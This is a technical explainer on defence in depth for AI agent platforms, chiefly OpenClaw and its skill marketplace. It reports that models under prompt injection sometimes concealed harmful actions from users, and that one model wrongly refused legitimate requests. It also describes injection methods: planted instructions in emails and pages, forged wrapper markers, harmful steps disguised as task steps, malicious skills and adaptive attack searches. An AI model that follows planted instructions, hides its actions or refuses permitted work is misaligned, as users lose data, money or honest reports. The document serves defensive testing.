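# Defence in depth for AI agent platforms: refusals, content wrappers, skill marketplace review and the attacks they miss

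## Agent platforms, skills and the attacks they face

An agent platform is software that connects a language model to tools, accounts, files and message channels so that it can act for a user. For example, the model can open an unpaid invoice, look for the payment in the user's bank statement and send a reminder. Users extend these platforms with skills, which are installable add-ons that consist of a text file of instructions, often with scripts and other files. Many skills come from skill marketplaces, which are public registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh. Users install skills from them, and sometimes the agents do so themselves. An attacker who tricks the model into following a malicious instruction can use whatever the user has connected to it.

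The best documented platform is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay, a WhatsApp relay. Willison (2026) used the project's version history to date its later names: Clawdis to December 2025, Clawdbot to January 2026, Moltbot to 27 January and OpenClaw to 30 January. Reports from early 2026 often use the older names. ClawHub is OpenClaw's public skill marketplace. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), anyone with a week-old account on the code-hosting site GitHub could publish there in its first months, and attackers soon published malicious skills.

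OpenClaw is one of many products that use skills. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that several dozen products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also uses it.

### From a message to an action

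Suppose a user sends a message from a phone asking for the total on a plumber's invoice, which is a PDF on a computer at home. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* (July 2026 version) describes how the platform handles such a message. The gateway, the process that stays connected to the chat services, receives the message and assigns it to a session, the running conversation with that user. The platform then assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: OpenClaw's base prompt, a list of available skills, some standing files from the user's workspace, and the conversation so far. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* treats this assembly as the most consequential engineering decision in such a system, because the model has no access to any user history or tools that the platform leaves out.

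The platform sends the context to the model, which returns either text for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its parameters. Here the model requests the tool that reads files and gives the location of the PDF. The model cannot open the file itself, so the platform's runtime intercepts the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model may now have the amount and return a sentence containing it, or the PDF may be a scan, in which case the model may request another tool to extract the text. This repeats until the model returns a plain reply or a time limit ends the run. In July 2026 OpenClaw's default limit was 48 hours, long enough for many tool calls that nobody watches. At the end the platform sends the answer to the chat and saves the exchange in a transcript, which it uses as the history for the next request.

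Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the corresponding loop in Claude Code. Anthropic also packages this loop as a kit that developers can embed in their own applications, so a company can run an agent platform without installing anything called an agent platform.

An operator can defend the loop at two points, by controlling which text enters the context and what happens after the model returns a tool call. OpenClaw has a hook at the second point that lets an add-on inspect the call and block it. Between the two points, the only defence is the model's own judgement.

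### What a skill contains and how it loads

A skill is a folder, and the only file it must contain is SKILL.md. A short header in that file gives the skill's name and describes what it does and when to use it. Below the header is free text in ordinary language. In Li and colleagues' example, a skill for PDF files, this text explains which script extracts a document's contents, which one merges documents, and what to do when the file is on the web. The folder may also hold scripts, templates, data, and further instruction files that SKILL.md mentions by name.

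*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from system prompts, tools and memory. A system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, is present in every session, whereas a skill's instructions enter the context only when a task calls for them. A tool performs one operation, such as a web search, while a skill can hold a whole procedure around that search, including what to do when it fails. An agent's memory of past events records what happened, while a skill records how to do something. The flexibility of skills also makes them harder to review, because a reviewer can check a typed tool against its schema before use but can verify a skill only in part.

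Skills load in three stages. When the agent starts, the platform places only the name and description of each skill in the system prompt. In OpenClaw, as of May 2026, each entry took about a hundred characters plus the length of the skill's name, description and file location. When a request arrives, the model compares it with these descriptions and, if one seems to fit, reads that skill's full SKILL.md into the context. It reads supplementary files only if the instructions call for them.

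Li and colleagues represent skill selection as a function r(q, m), which equals 1 when the model finds the metadata m relevant to the request q and 0 otherwise. Because the skill's author writes m, an attacker can word the description to attract requests worth attacking, such as those that involve passwords or money. When a skill's instructions call for a script, the agent runs it and only the output enters the context, not the source code. A model that would refuse to run a plainly malicious program may therefore run one without having read it.

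According to OpenClaw's skills documentation of May 2026, one command copies a skill from ClawHub into the current agent's workspace, and an option puts it in a folder shared by every agent on the machine. The same command can install skills from a Git repository or a local folder, and those skills may never have been on ClawHub. A workspace skill overrides a bundled skill with the same name, so a newly installed skill can replace one that shipped with the software.

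### Why a skill acts with the agent's authority

When OpenClaw announced in February 2026 that VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, would scan ClawHub, it described skills as code that runs in the agent's context with access to the user's tools and data. A skill's scripts have this access because the agent starts them through the same shell it uses for its other commands. Unless a sandbox or another control restricts them, they run with the permissions of the account the agent runs under.

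A skill's text gets its authority from where the platform puts it. The platform lists skills in the system prompt, alongside the operator's own instructions, and treats the body of an activated skill as an extension of that prompt. Nothing marks the text as written by a third party. It is less certain how a model will behave when a skill contradicts the user. Li and colleagues report that behaviour varies between models under identical attacks.

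They call the resulting problem the consent gap. Let A be the set of all actions the agent can take, and D the smaller set that a skill declares in its description and header. A user who installs the skill reads about D but grants permission for all of A, so the skill's author can also use the actions outside D. The grant covers both reading and deleting files, and it lasts into later sessions without asking the user again. The worst problem for the reviewer is that the grant attaches to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its contents, so anyone who later edits the skill inherits the existing approval.

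An optional header field lets an author name the tools that a skill may use, but the standard does not require platforms to enforce it. Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it. The privileges of scripts also vary by platform. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted interface but with the local user's full rights under Claude Code, unless the user turns on Claude Code's isolation modes. Because a skill's power depends on the installation, an operator has to assess it for each one.

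Earlier add-ons were more restricted. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024, ran on the plugin provider's servers, could perform only the operations listed in a typed manifest, and had to pass a review before publication. They attracted few developers and users, partly because writing one took programming skill and a manifest of remote calls could not express a long procedure. Skills removed both obstacles, but they also removed the manifest, which had shown reviewers what an add-on could do. In May 2026, OpenClaw advised users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

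### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker addresses the model. For example, a customer might tell a bookshop's agent, which should discuss only orders, to forget about orders and write a limerick. If the agent writes it, the injection has worked.

Prompt injection is indirect when the instruction arrives in content that the agent reads. For example, a user asks for a summary of a recipe, and the web page contains an instruction for any AI system to end its summary with the word "pineapple". The agent complies, although the user didn't ask for this and the person who wrote the instruction had no access to the agent. An attacker could use the same mechanism to request the user's files.

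Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because instructions and data reach them as one text. Database programmers solve a similar problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values through separate channels so that the database never runs a value as a command. Li and colleagues point out, in the case of skills, that a language model has no such second channel. When OpenClaw announced its present name in January 2026, it told users that prompt injection was still unsolved across the industry.

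Malicious skills are harder to defend against than malicious web pages. A defence can try to stop the agent from treating anything on a web page as an instruction, but users install skills so that the agent will follow the instructions in them. The defence must therefore determine whether an instruction serves the user, which depends on what the skill is for and what the user asked.

### Defence in depth and the five attack classes

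Defence in depth means using several controls, each meant to catch what another misses. When OpenClaw announced virus scanning for ClawHub, it used the term and admitted that a skill with harmful instructions in plain language would not trigger a virus signature. Another control has to check those instructions, and a third has to limit the damage when that check fails.

How much a second control adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. Take invented figures: a marketplace scan misses one malicious skill in ten, and the agent's model goes along with one malicious skill in ten. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, one attack in a hundred gets past both. The general formula is

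P(both fail) = P(scan misses) × P(model complies, given that the scan missed).

The last term is the main concern because it can approach 1 if the scan itself relies on a language model. Both models may then judge the same polite paragraph harmless, and together they would stop barely more attacks than the scan alone. A rule that blocks network traffic does not depend on how a paragraph reads, so it is more likely to stop an attack that both models miss.

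Whether a control can catch an attack also depends on where the harmful part is when the check runs. The five classes below differ mainly in that location.

1. An openly harmful instruction. The text asks without disguise for something like the deletion of the user's files. It may come in a message, a web page or a skill.
2. A disguised instruction in content the agent reads. An email, page or document contains an indirect prompt injection that resembles a normal part of the task.
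3. A skill that is malicious when published. The harm is in the package from the start, in its text or its scripts, so a good enough review could find it.
4. A skill that turns malicious after approval. Reviewers and user saw a clean version, and the harm comes later, in an update or from a web address that the skill contacts when it runs. This is a staged attack, one whose harmful part arrives after the skill or content has passed its check.
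5. An attack that stays in memory, configuration or scheduled jobs. It continues after the email or skill that brought it has gone, which makes it a persistent attack. Many agents read files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at startup for standing instructions, and a skill that edits one of them changes how the agent behaves in sessions where the skill itself never runs.

A single attack can fall into more than one class: a poisoned update may leave a scheduled job behind.

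The defences below are roughly in order, starting at the outer edge of the platform. This order adapts the trust boundaries in OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*.

1. Channel access rules turn away messages from senders whom the operator has not approved.
2. Marketplace review, made up of scans, model judgements, reports and human decisions, determines whether anyone can install a skill.
3. Update controls keep a skill at the version that somebody checked, or repeat the check when it changes.
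4. A content wrapper places markers and a warning around outside text to tell the model that it is data and not instructions.
5. Refusal is the model's own decision not to carry out an instruction it judges harmful or unauthorised.
6. Tool permissions restrict which tools the agent may call, and exec approval requires a rule or a prompt to permit a shell command before the agent runs it.
7. A sandbox limits which files, processes and networks a command can reach.
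8. Inspection of memory, configuration and scheduled jobs finds what an attack has left behind.

Few attacks pass through all eight defences. An email never passes through a marketplace, and the text of a skill normally enters the context without a wrapper because the platform treats it as trusted instructions. The stack has a coverage gap where a defence never examines an attack class or a data path, or examines it without stopping anything. To find these gaps, an operator has to trace each class of attack along its route and note which defences it meets, rather than just count the defences.

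## Testing what the agent refuses on its own

A model on an agent platform needs two separate abilities. It must refuse harmful requests from its user, such as one to write ransomware, and ignore instructions that somebody else has planted in an email, page or file. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call an attack on the first ability a jailbreak, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer. In a prompt injection, which attacks the second ability, an outsider works against the user.

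A planted instruction can look harmless. In one test scenario from 2026, a marketing email tells the agent to mark another message as read and leave it out of the summary. Agents mark messages as read all day. The harm here is that the other message contains a contract deadline and the user never asked the agent to hide it. A model that only looks for dangerous requests would find nothing to refuse, so a good score on harmful requests says little about injection. Anthropic tested the two separately in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and safety tests.)

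Agents that take messages from several people also need a test for direct injection. For example, a colleague in a shared chat channel could try to override an operator's rule without asking for anything illegal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures direct injection separately from indirect injection.

### How training and written rules produce refusals

Developers train both abilities into the model. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, work through many examples of how its written behaviour rules apply to particular situations. OpenAI also used adversarial training, in which the model learns to resist attacks from an automated attacker called GPT-Red while still completing legitimate tasks.

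An operator cannot retrain the model but can put rules in the system prompt. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy that lists when they must stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In simulated workplace applications, the policy reduced the share of cases with an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment, from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, since training had already removed most of the errors. The tests were difficult because of ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions, so they didn't measure how well the policy would work against an attacker who had read it.

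Trained refusals and written rules both depend on the model recognising the harm. A rule about purchases works only if the model recognises that the next step is a purchase. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) points out that a trained refusal fails when the model misses the intent behind an injection. It proposes a separate validator instead and argues that rules in the prompt give no protection once an attacker controls the model. That is fair, but models differ greatly in how often an attacker gains that control.

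A published score may also reflect safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals as one of several layers, alongside classifiers that run outside the model and detection after the event. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the production safeguards, but for the injection test it gave an outside firm a version with safeguards enabled. An operator who reaches the model by another route may not have the same safeguards.

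### The arena of 272,000 attacks

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* (version of 8 September 2026) recommends the latest and best tier of model for any agent that can run tools. It bases this advice on a public competition that it says involved 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the original paper on the competition, which the security firm Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000.

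Each scenario gave the participant a conversation between a user and an agent with one gap in it, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. The participant filled the gap and watched what the agent did next. An attack normally had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final reply hid this from the user. OpenClaw describes both checks as required in every scenario, but nine of the 41 used only one. The published rates cover only 37 scenarios because they leave out four from an opening round.

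Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least some attacks succeeded against every model. They succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 0.5% understates how often Opus 4.5 does something harmful when it meets an injection, because most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the reply also concealed the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions passed that check, so it must have acted in roughly 2% of attempts. An operator whose agent can send money should use the higher figure, since telling the user afterwards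 doesn't bring the money back.

Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers rarely have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. But the rates also count every idle or clumsy attempt, which lowers them. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model against all the models, the attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL.

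OpenClaw notes that within a model family, more capable models were more robust. Across families the link was weak, with a correlation of -0.31 between attack success rate and score on a difficult science test, which was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. An operator should therefore choose a model based on its injection results rather than assume that the most capable model is the safest.

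### Injection rates in the newer system cards

Gray Swan has repeated the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Developers now use attacks from the arena as a benchmark. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of up to 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to the system card passage in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For the previous version, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. For Muse Spark, the best model from another company, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%. In OpenAI's test two months later, attackers succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

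| Test | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public arena, every try counted (Dziemian and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | not measured |
| Arena benchmark, Anthropic's figures (Schneier on Security) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Arena benchmark, Anthropic's figures (Schneier on Security) | GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| Arena benchmark, OpenAI's figures (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 27.0% within 15 |
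| Arena benchmark, OpenAI's figures (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% within 15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is 20.0% from one company and 27.0% from the other, so the two tests must have differed in their attacks or settings. The table therefore doesn't show that Astra is exactly four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. Comparisons within each card are more reliable, and both cards show a large improvement over the company's previous model.

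Astra looks more resistant in OpenAI's internal test than in Gray Swan's. It resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the internal test, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI had also trained Astra against. The Gray Swan figure is more useful to an operator because its attacks come from outside OpenAI.

Results also vary with what the agent is doing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In the 2026 arena paper, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often when it operated a graphical interface (1.1%) than when it called tools (0.6%), although most other models were weaker when calling tools. A browser test therefore doesn't show how well an agent that reads mail and runs commands will resist attacks.

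### What adaptive attackers achieve

An adaptive attacker observes a defence and revises the attack until it works. OpenClaw warns that published success rates for such attackers exceed 80% against state-of-the-art defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For most of the 12, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

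The team searched for attacks in a loop, in which a program or person proposes an attack, scores how close it came, keeps the best candidates and changes them for the next round. Versions of this included training a language model to write better attacks, breeding and mutating candidates, and running a competition with more than 500 human participants. Two of the defences tried to keep the model on the user's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the outside content. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search raised the success rate above 95% for both defences. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step of the user's task, so the reminder about the task didn't help.

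These percentages are compatible with the arena's 0.5% because they measure different things. The arena divides successes by all attempts, including those the attacker learned from, whereas Nasr and colleagues measured what an attacker could achieve after a long search. They assumed large computing resources and didn't try to find out how little computing power a successful attack needs. They also tested add-on defences from 2025 and earlier, so their results don't show how Opus 5 or Astra would fare under the same search. Their work does establish that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence about an attacker who can keep trying.

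The same holds for harmful requests from users. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, Anthropic reports attack success over campaigns of up to 200 attempts. A later VentureBeat article cites a test by the firm Promptfoo in which the jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns.

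### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^100). That chance passes 50% at 139 attempts. If the success rate is 8.5% per attempt, ten attempts give a 59% chance.

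Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, which assumes independence, comes close for ten attempts, at 38%, but predicts 99% for 100.

The formula overestimates the chance of a successful attack because success rates differ between scenarios. If attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, the average rate is still 0.5%. But 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because repeated attempts don't help in the other nine. An operator who finds out which scenarios are weak can restrict the tools they involve and leave the rest alone.

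Attackers can improve their odds by reusing attacks that work. In the arena, successes against several models came faster after roughly 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, which Dziemian and colleagues think may be when participants found a strategy and reused it. When the researchers retried attacks on the same Claude or GPT model they had already beaten, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found one such attack therefore has much better odds than 0.5%. If the attacker sends the same email to a hundred similar agents, the results also won't be independent, and the email may fail against nearly all of them or succeed against half.

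The 39% figure roughly illustrates why small rates matter at scale. It may be too high for scattered attacks by strangers, and it is probably far too low for an attacker who has tested the attack on a copy of the agent.

### When the instruction comes from an installed skill

Installed skills, whose text the platform treats as trusted, need tests of their own. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 attacks built around 47 ordinary tasks. The user's request is always harmless, and the attack is in the skill's instructions or in supporting files such as helper scripts, stored notes and reference documents. After each run, a program checks the files and logs the agent left behind for evidence of the unsafe behaviour.

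Attack success rates ranged from 15.5%, for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, to 50.3%, for OpenAI's Codex with GLM-5.1. With Claude Code, the rate for GLM-5.1 was 33.5%, so the platform accounts for part of the result. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed more of the users' tasks than any other combination, but 41.8% of the attacks against it succeeded.

Plausible instructions worked far better than open tampering. Attacks that misled the agent through altered examples, summaries or reference material succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for attacks that interfered with the programs or settings used to run the task. Opus 4.6 was more robust but showed the same pattern, at 32.0% and 7.7%. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because misleading context looks relevant to the task, while agents are more cautious about changes to running software. But plausibility doesn't fully explain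 the results, because attacks through poisoned dependencies and knowledge sources averaged only 20.1%.

The 15.5% for skills can't be compared directly with the arena's 0.5% for emails, because the researchers designed each skill case to work and checked that attacks of each general type could succeed, whereas the arena's rate includes every failed attempt. The skill tests also predate Opus 5 and Astra, and they leave out skills that change over time.

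Giving Codex a written policy on what to trust reduced successful attacks on a subset of 60 cases, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Guardrails on Claude Code's tool calls blocked several risky actions without lowering the overall success rate.

Refusal has even less effect when the harm is in a script. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) generated malicious skills and ran each in a real coding agent inside a monitored sandbox to see whether the harmful behaviour occurred. It did for 94.5% of the skills with planted code and 75.8% of those with planted instructions. The generator used the results to improve later samples, so these aren't attack success rates. They are still consistent with how skills run, because a script only has to be started, whereas planted instructions work only if the model follows them.

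### A test procedure for operators

Refusal tests should cover the installed agent, not just the model behind it. The test setup should have the same platform version, system prompt, tools and skills, but with dummies in place of real accounts and outside services. Each tool call should be logged as the model requests it, before exec approval or the sandbox can stop it, because otherwise a blocked command will look like a refusal. A second run with those controls active then shows what they add.

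The cases should cover these situations:

| Case | What happens | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | The user asks for something the rules forbid | The agent declines and calls no harmful tool |
| Attempted override | A permitted sender asks the agent to drop an operator's rule | The agent keeps the rule |
| Planted instruction | An email, page, document or tool result asks for an action the user didn't request | The agent finishes the user's task and leaves the action out |
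| Overt skill | An installed skill openly asks for a destructive step unrelated to the task | The agent leaves out the step or asks the user |
| Plausible skill | An installed skill presents an unauthorised step as normal procedure | The agent leaves out the step or asks the user |
| Legitimate work | The user asks for ordinary tasks, some with sensitive steps that the user has authorised | The agent completes them |

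*OpenSkillRisk* (2026) has a useful checklist for the skill cases. The user's request should be harmless and shouldn't reveal the danger. Using the skill should be a reasonable choice for the agent, and it should be possible to finish the task without the unsafe action. After the run, the tester should check that the agent reached the point where it could have taken that action, because a run that crashed earlier doesn't show whether the agent would have avoided it.

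Ready-made attacks save work but can give misleading results. Dziemian and colleagues published their test software and 95 successful attacks on Qwen. They chose these attacks because none worked on any closed model in the study, so an operator who runs them against a Claude or GPT model and sees no failures has learned almost nothing. The full benchmark is available for evaluation on request. After the fixed cases, a skilled tester should get a set number of attempts per scenario, with the chance to see each result and revise the attack.

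Fifteen runs per case are enough to report the same kind of figure as the system cards, but not to show that a failure rate is low. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n clean runs. Fifteen clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 18%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 clean runs. The 300 runs should cover many different cases, because repeating one case provides little evidence about the others. Results should include both the share of runs that failed and the share of cases that failed at least once.

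Testers should count a failure as soon as the agent commits to the unsafe step. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, labels a run unsafe even if a technical error later stops the action. Testers should judge the run by its tool calls, changed files and network logs, because the agent's reply may look ordinary even after a successful attack. They should record separately whether the agent told the user what it had done.

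Finally, operators should give the same installation legitimate work with no attack present and count wrongful refusals, needless requests for confirmation and unfinished tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related Claude Code tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Agents also often fail without an attack. In a subset of Jin and colleagues' tests, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 50.0% of tasks in clean runs and 31.7% under attack. Without the clean runs, an operator might blame the attacks for all of the unfinished work. Operators should repeat the whole test whenever the model, the system prompt or the platform version changes, and run it on every model that the agent can switch to.

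## Marking outside content as untrusted

A content wrapper marks outside text as untrusted, so the model doesn't have to work out from the wording alone whether a sentence came from the user or a stranger. But the model can still act on the wrapped text, and the wrapper only helps where the platform applies it.

### How OpenClaw wraps a web page

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a planted instruction. OpenClaw handles the page like this:

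1. The web tool fetches the page and extracts its text.
2. The platform's code searches the text for imitations of its own boundary markers and replaces them with a placeholder. Otherwise the page could include a fake closing marker, and whatever came after it would seem to be outside the wrapper.
3. The code removes control tokens, the special strings that tell some models where a new speaker's turn begins.
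4. The code puts one marker before the text and another after it, and adds a label for the source, such as web fetch or email. For an email it also adds the sender and subject, which it cleans in the same way because an attacker may have written them.
5. On most paths, the code attaches a warning.
6. The platform adds the result to the context, and the model reads it.

Control tokens matter most for self-hosted models. Some servers convert the written form of a control token into the actual token even when it appears in a web page, so a page could forge a system message. As of 8 September 2026, OpenClaw removed the written forms used by several open model families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Hosted providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do their own cleaning.

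The filter that searches for imitation markers has to catch inexact copies too, because a model may accept them as genuine. Mint Security's *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected* (2026), an audit of OpenClaw's February code, found that the filter caught exact copies and some look-alike characters but missed other variations. Later code covers more look-alikes and ignores invisible characters. It also gives each pair of markers a random 64-bit identifier, which someone writing a web page can't guess. But a forged marker with the wrong identifier fails only if the model compares that identifier with the real one.

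The warning tells the model not to treat the text as instructions and to ignore requests to delete data, run commands, reveal sensitive information or message third parties. It makes an exception for commands that suit the user's actual request, so the model still has to judge what the user wanted. An attacker can try to exploit that exception by presenting the harmful action as a necessary part of the task. Some text has markers and a label but no warning, including lists of browser tabs and files that other programs submit through OpenClaw's OpenResponses interface.

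Code can guarantee that the markers are present and that known imitations and control tokens are removed, but not that the model will treat the marked text as untrusted. OpenClaw also compares some outside text with a list of phrases common in injections. In the version Mint Security audited, a match only produced a log entry, and the text still went to the model. The log may help someone investigate an attack afterwards.

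### Earlier research on separating instructions from data

*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier attempts to make models treat some text as less authoritative. Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the developer and the developer outranks the user. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed structured queries, which format the instruction and the data as separate parts. Fujinuma and colleagues describe the trained hierarchy as brittle under attack.

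The early test results for defences that mark outside text as untrusted are now mainly of historical interest. Nasr and colleagues re-tested one of these defences, the 2024 method Spotlighting, in 2025. It was one of two defences whose attack success rates rose from as little as 1% to more than 95% when the researchers searched for new attacks.

These results don't give a success rate for OpenClaw's wrapper with a model from late 2026. Neither does Mint Security's audit, which reviewed the code but didn't run attacks. An operator can measure the wrapper's effect by running the same planted emails through a test installation twice, once normally and once with mail wrapping turned off in the settings. OpenClaw advises keeping mail wrapping on in production and isolating any agent that runs without it.

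### What the February audit found

Mint Security searched version 2026.2.9 for every call to a wrapping function and rechecked some of its findings in version 2026.2.12. The table compares its results with later documentation and code.

| Data path | February 2026 audit | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | Wrapped | Still wrapped in September 2026 |
| Web search | Wrapped for Perplexity and Brave; for Grok only from 2026.2.12 | Wrapped, without the warning |
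| Mail and webhooks | Wrapped | Wrapped by default; a setting turns it off |
| Browser snapshots, tabs and console | Not listed | Wrapped from 2026.2.12 |
| Text from attached documents | Not listed | Wrapped in September 2026 |
| Output of shell commands | Not wrapped | September documentation doesn't settle it |
| Skill files | Not wrapped | September documentation doesn't settle it |
| Scheduled sessions | Not wrapped | September documentation lists only a setting to turn wrapping off |

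Webhooks are messages that other services send to the agent automatically. OpenClaw Lab, which hosts a third-party copy of the documentation, also describes webhook contents as wrapped by default.

The gap in coverage of shell output mattered because skills often use shell commands to fetch web content. Mint Security's example was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Its skill instructed the agent to check the site every 30 minutes and to use a command-line program for every request, so other agents' posts entered the context as plain command output. If the skill had used OpenClaw's web fetch tool, the posts would have arrived with markers and a warning. A skill developer could therefore bypass the wrapper, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing a different tool.

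Mint Security cites research that found hidden injections in about 2.6% of Moltbook posts. If the injections were spread at random, a feed of 15 posts would contain at least one about a third of the time (1 − 0.974^15 ≈ 33%). An agent that checked the feed every half hour would encounter several a day, although most might fail against a resistant model. Mint Security suggested that operators rewrite skills that fetch content by other means to use the web fetch tool, and asked OpenClaw to wrap the output of any command that makes a network request.

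The code wrapped a session's opening message only if the session's identifier began with the prefix for external hooks. Scheduled jobs had a different prefix, so the code treated their opening messages as trusted. That is reasonable for a reminder the user wrote but not for a job whose message contains outside text.

The documentation doesn't make clear how much of this OpenClaw has fixed. The September version lists a setting that turns off wrapping for scheduled jobs, but this doesn't establish that wrapping is normally on, because the setting already existed in February, when the code checked it only for hook sessions. The documentation also describes control tokens as being removed uniformly across fetch and read tools. If the agent opens SKILL.md with one of those read tools, even skill text might now arrive wrapped. Settling these questions requires testing the installed version.

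### How text loses its label

Wrapped text can lose its wrapper when the platform copies it. OpenClaw's browser tool, for example, kept a raw copy of its result in a separate details field, which the platform could later include when it replayed or summarised the conversation for the model. OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden untrusted web tool transcripts* began wrapping browser output and removed the details field from replay and summarisation. OpenClaw (2026) listed the change in the release notes for version 2026.2.12.

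Three later bugs had worse effects because they put outside text into the channel OpenClaw uses for its own system messages. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026), an advisory from 9 April, covers output from background processes, including shell commands that finish after the agent has moved on. The platform could report this output as a trusted system event, and an injection in it could influence later turns. GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) describes the same fault for webhooks that wake the agent. The webhook's sender had to authenticate, but an approved service can still pass on text from a stranger.

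The third bug affected scheduled agents started by a webhook. Before version 2026.4.20, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026), OpenClaw could record their output as trusted system events. A message could therefore enter through a wrapped path, pass through one agent and reach another as a trusted notice, and an operator who checked only the first step would have missed the problem.

### Why wrappers don't fit skills

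Users install skills for their instructions, so a wrapper that tells the model not to follow those instructions defeats the purpose. If OpenClaw put its standard warning on a skill for PDF files, the model would have to ignore the warning to run the extraction script. If the platform leaves skills unwrapped, a malicious instruction has the same status as a legitimate one.

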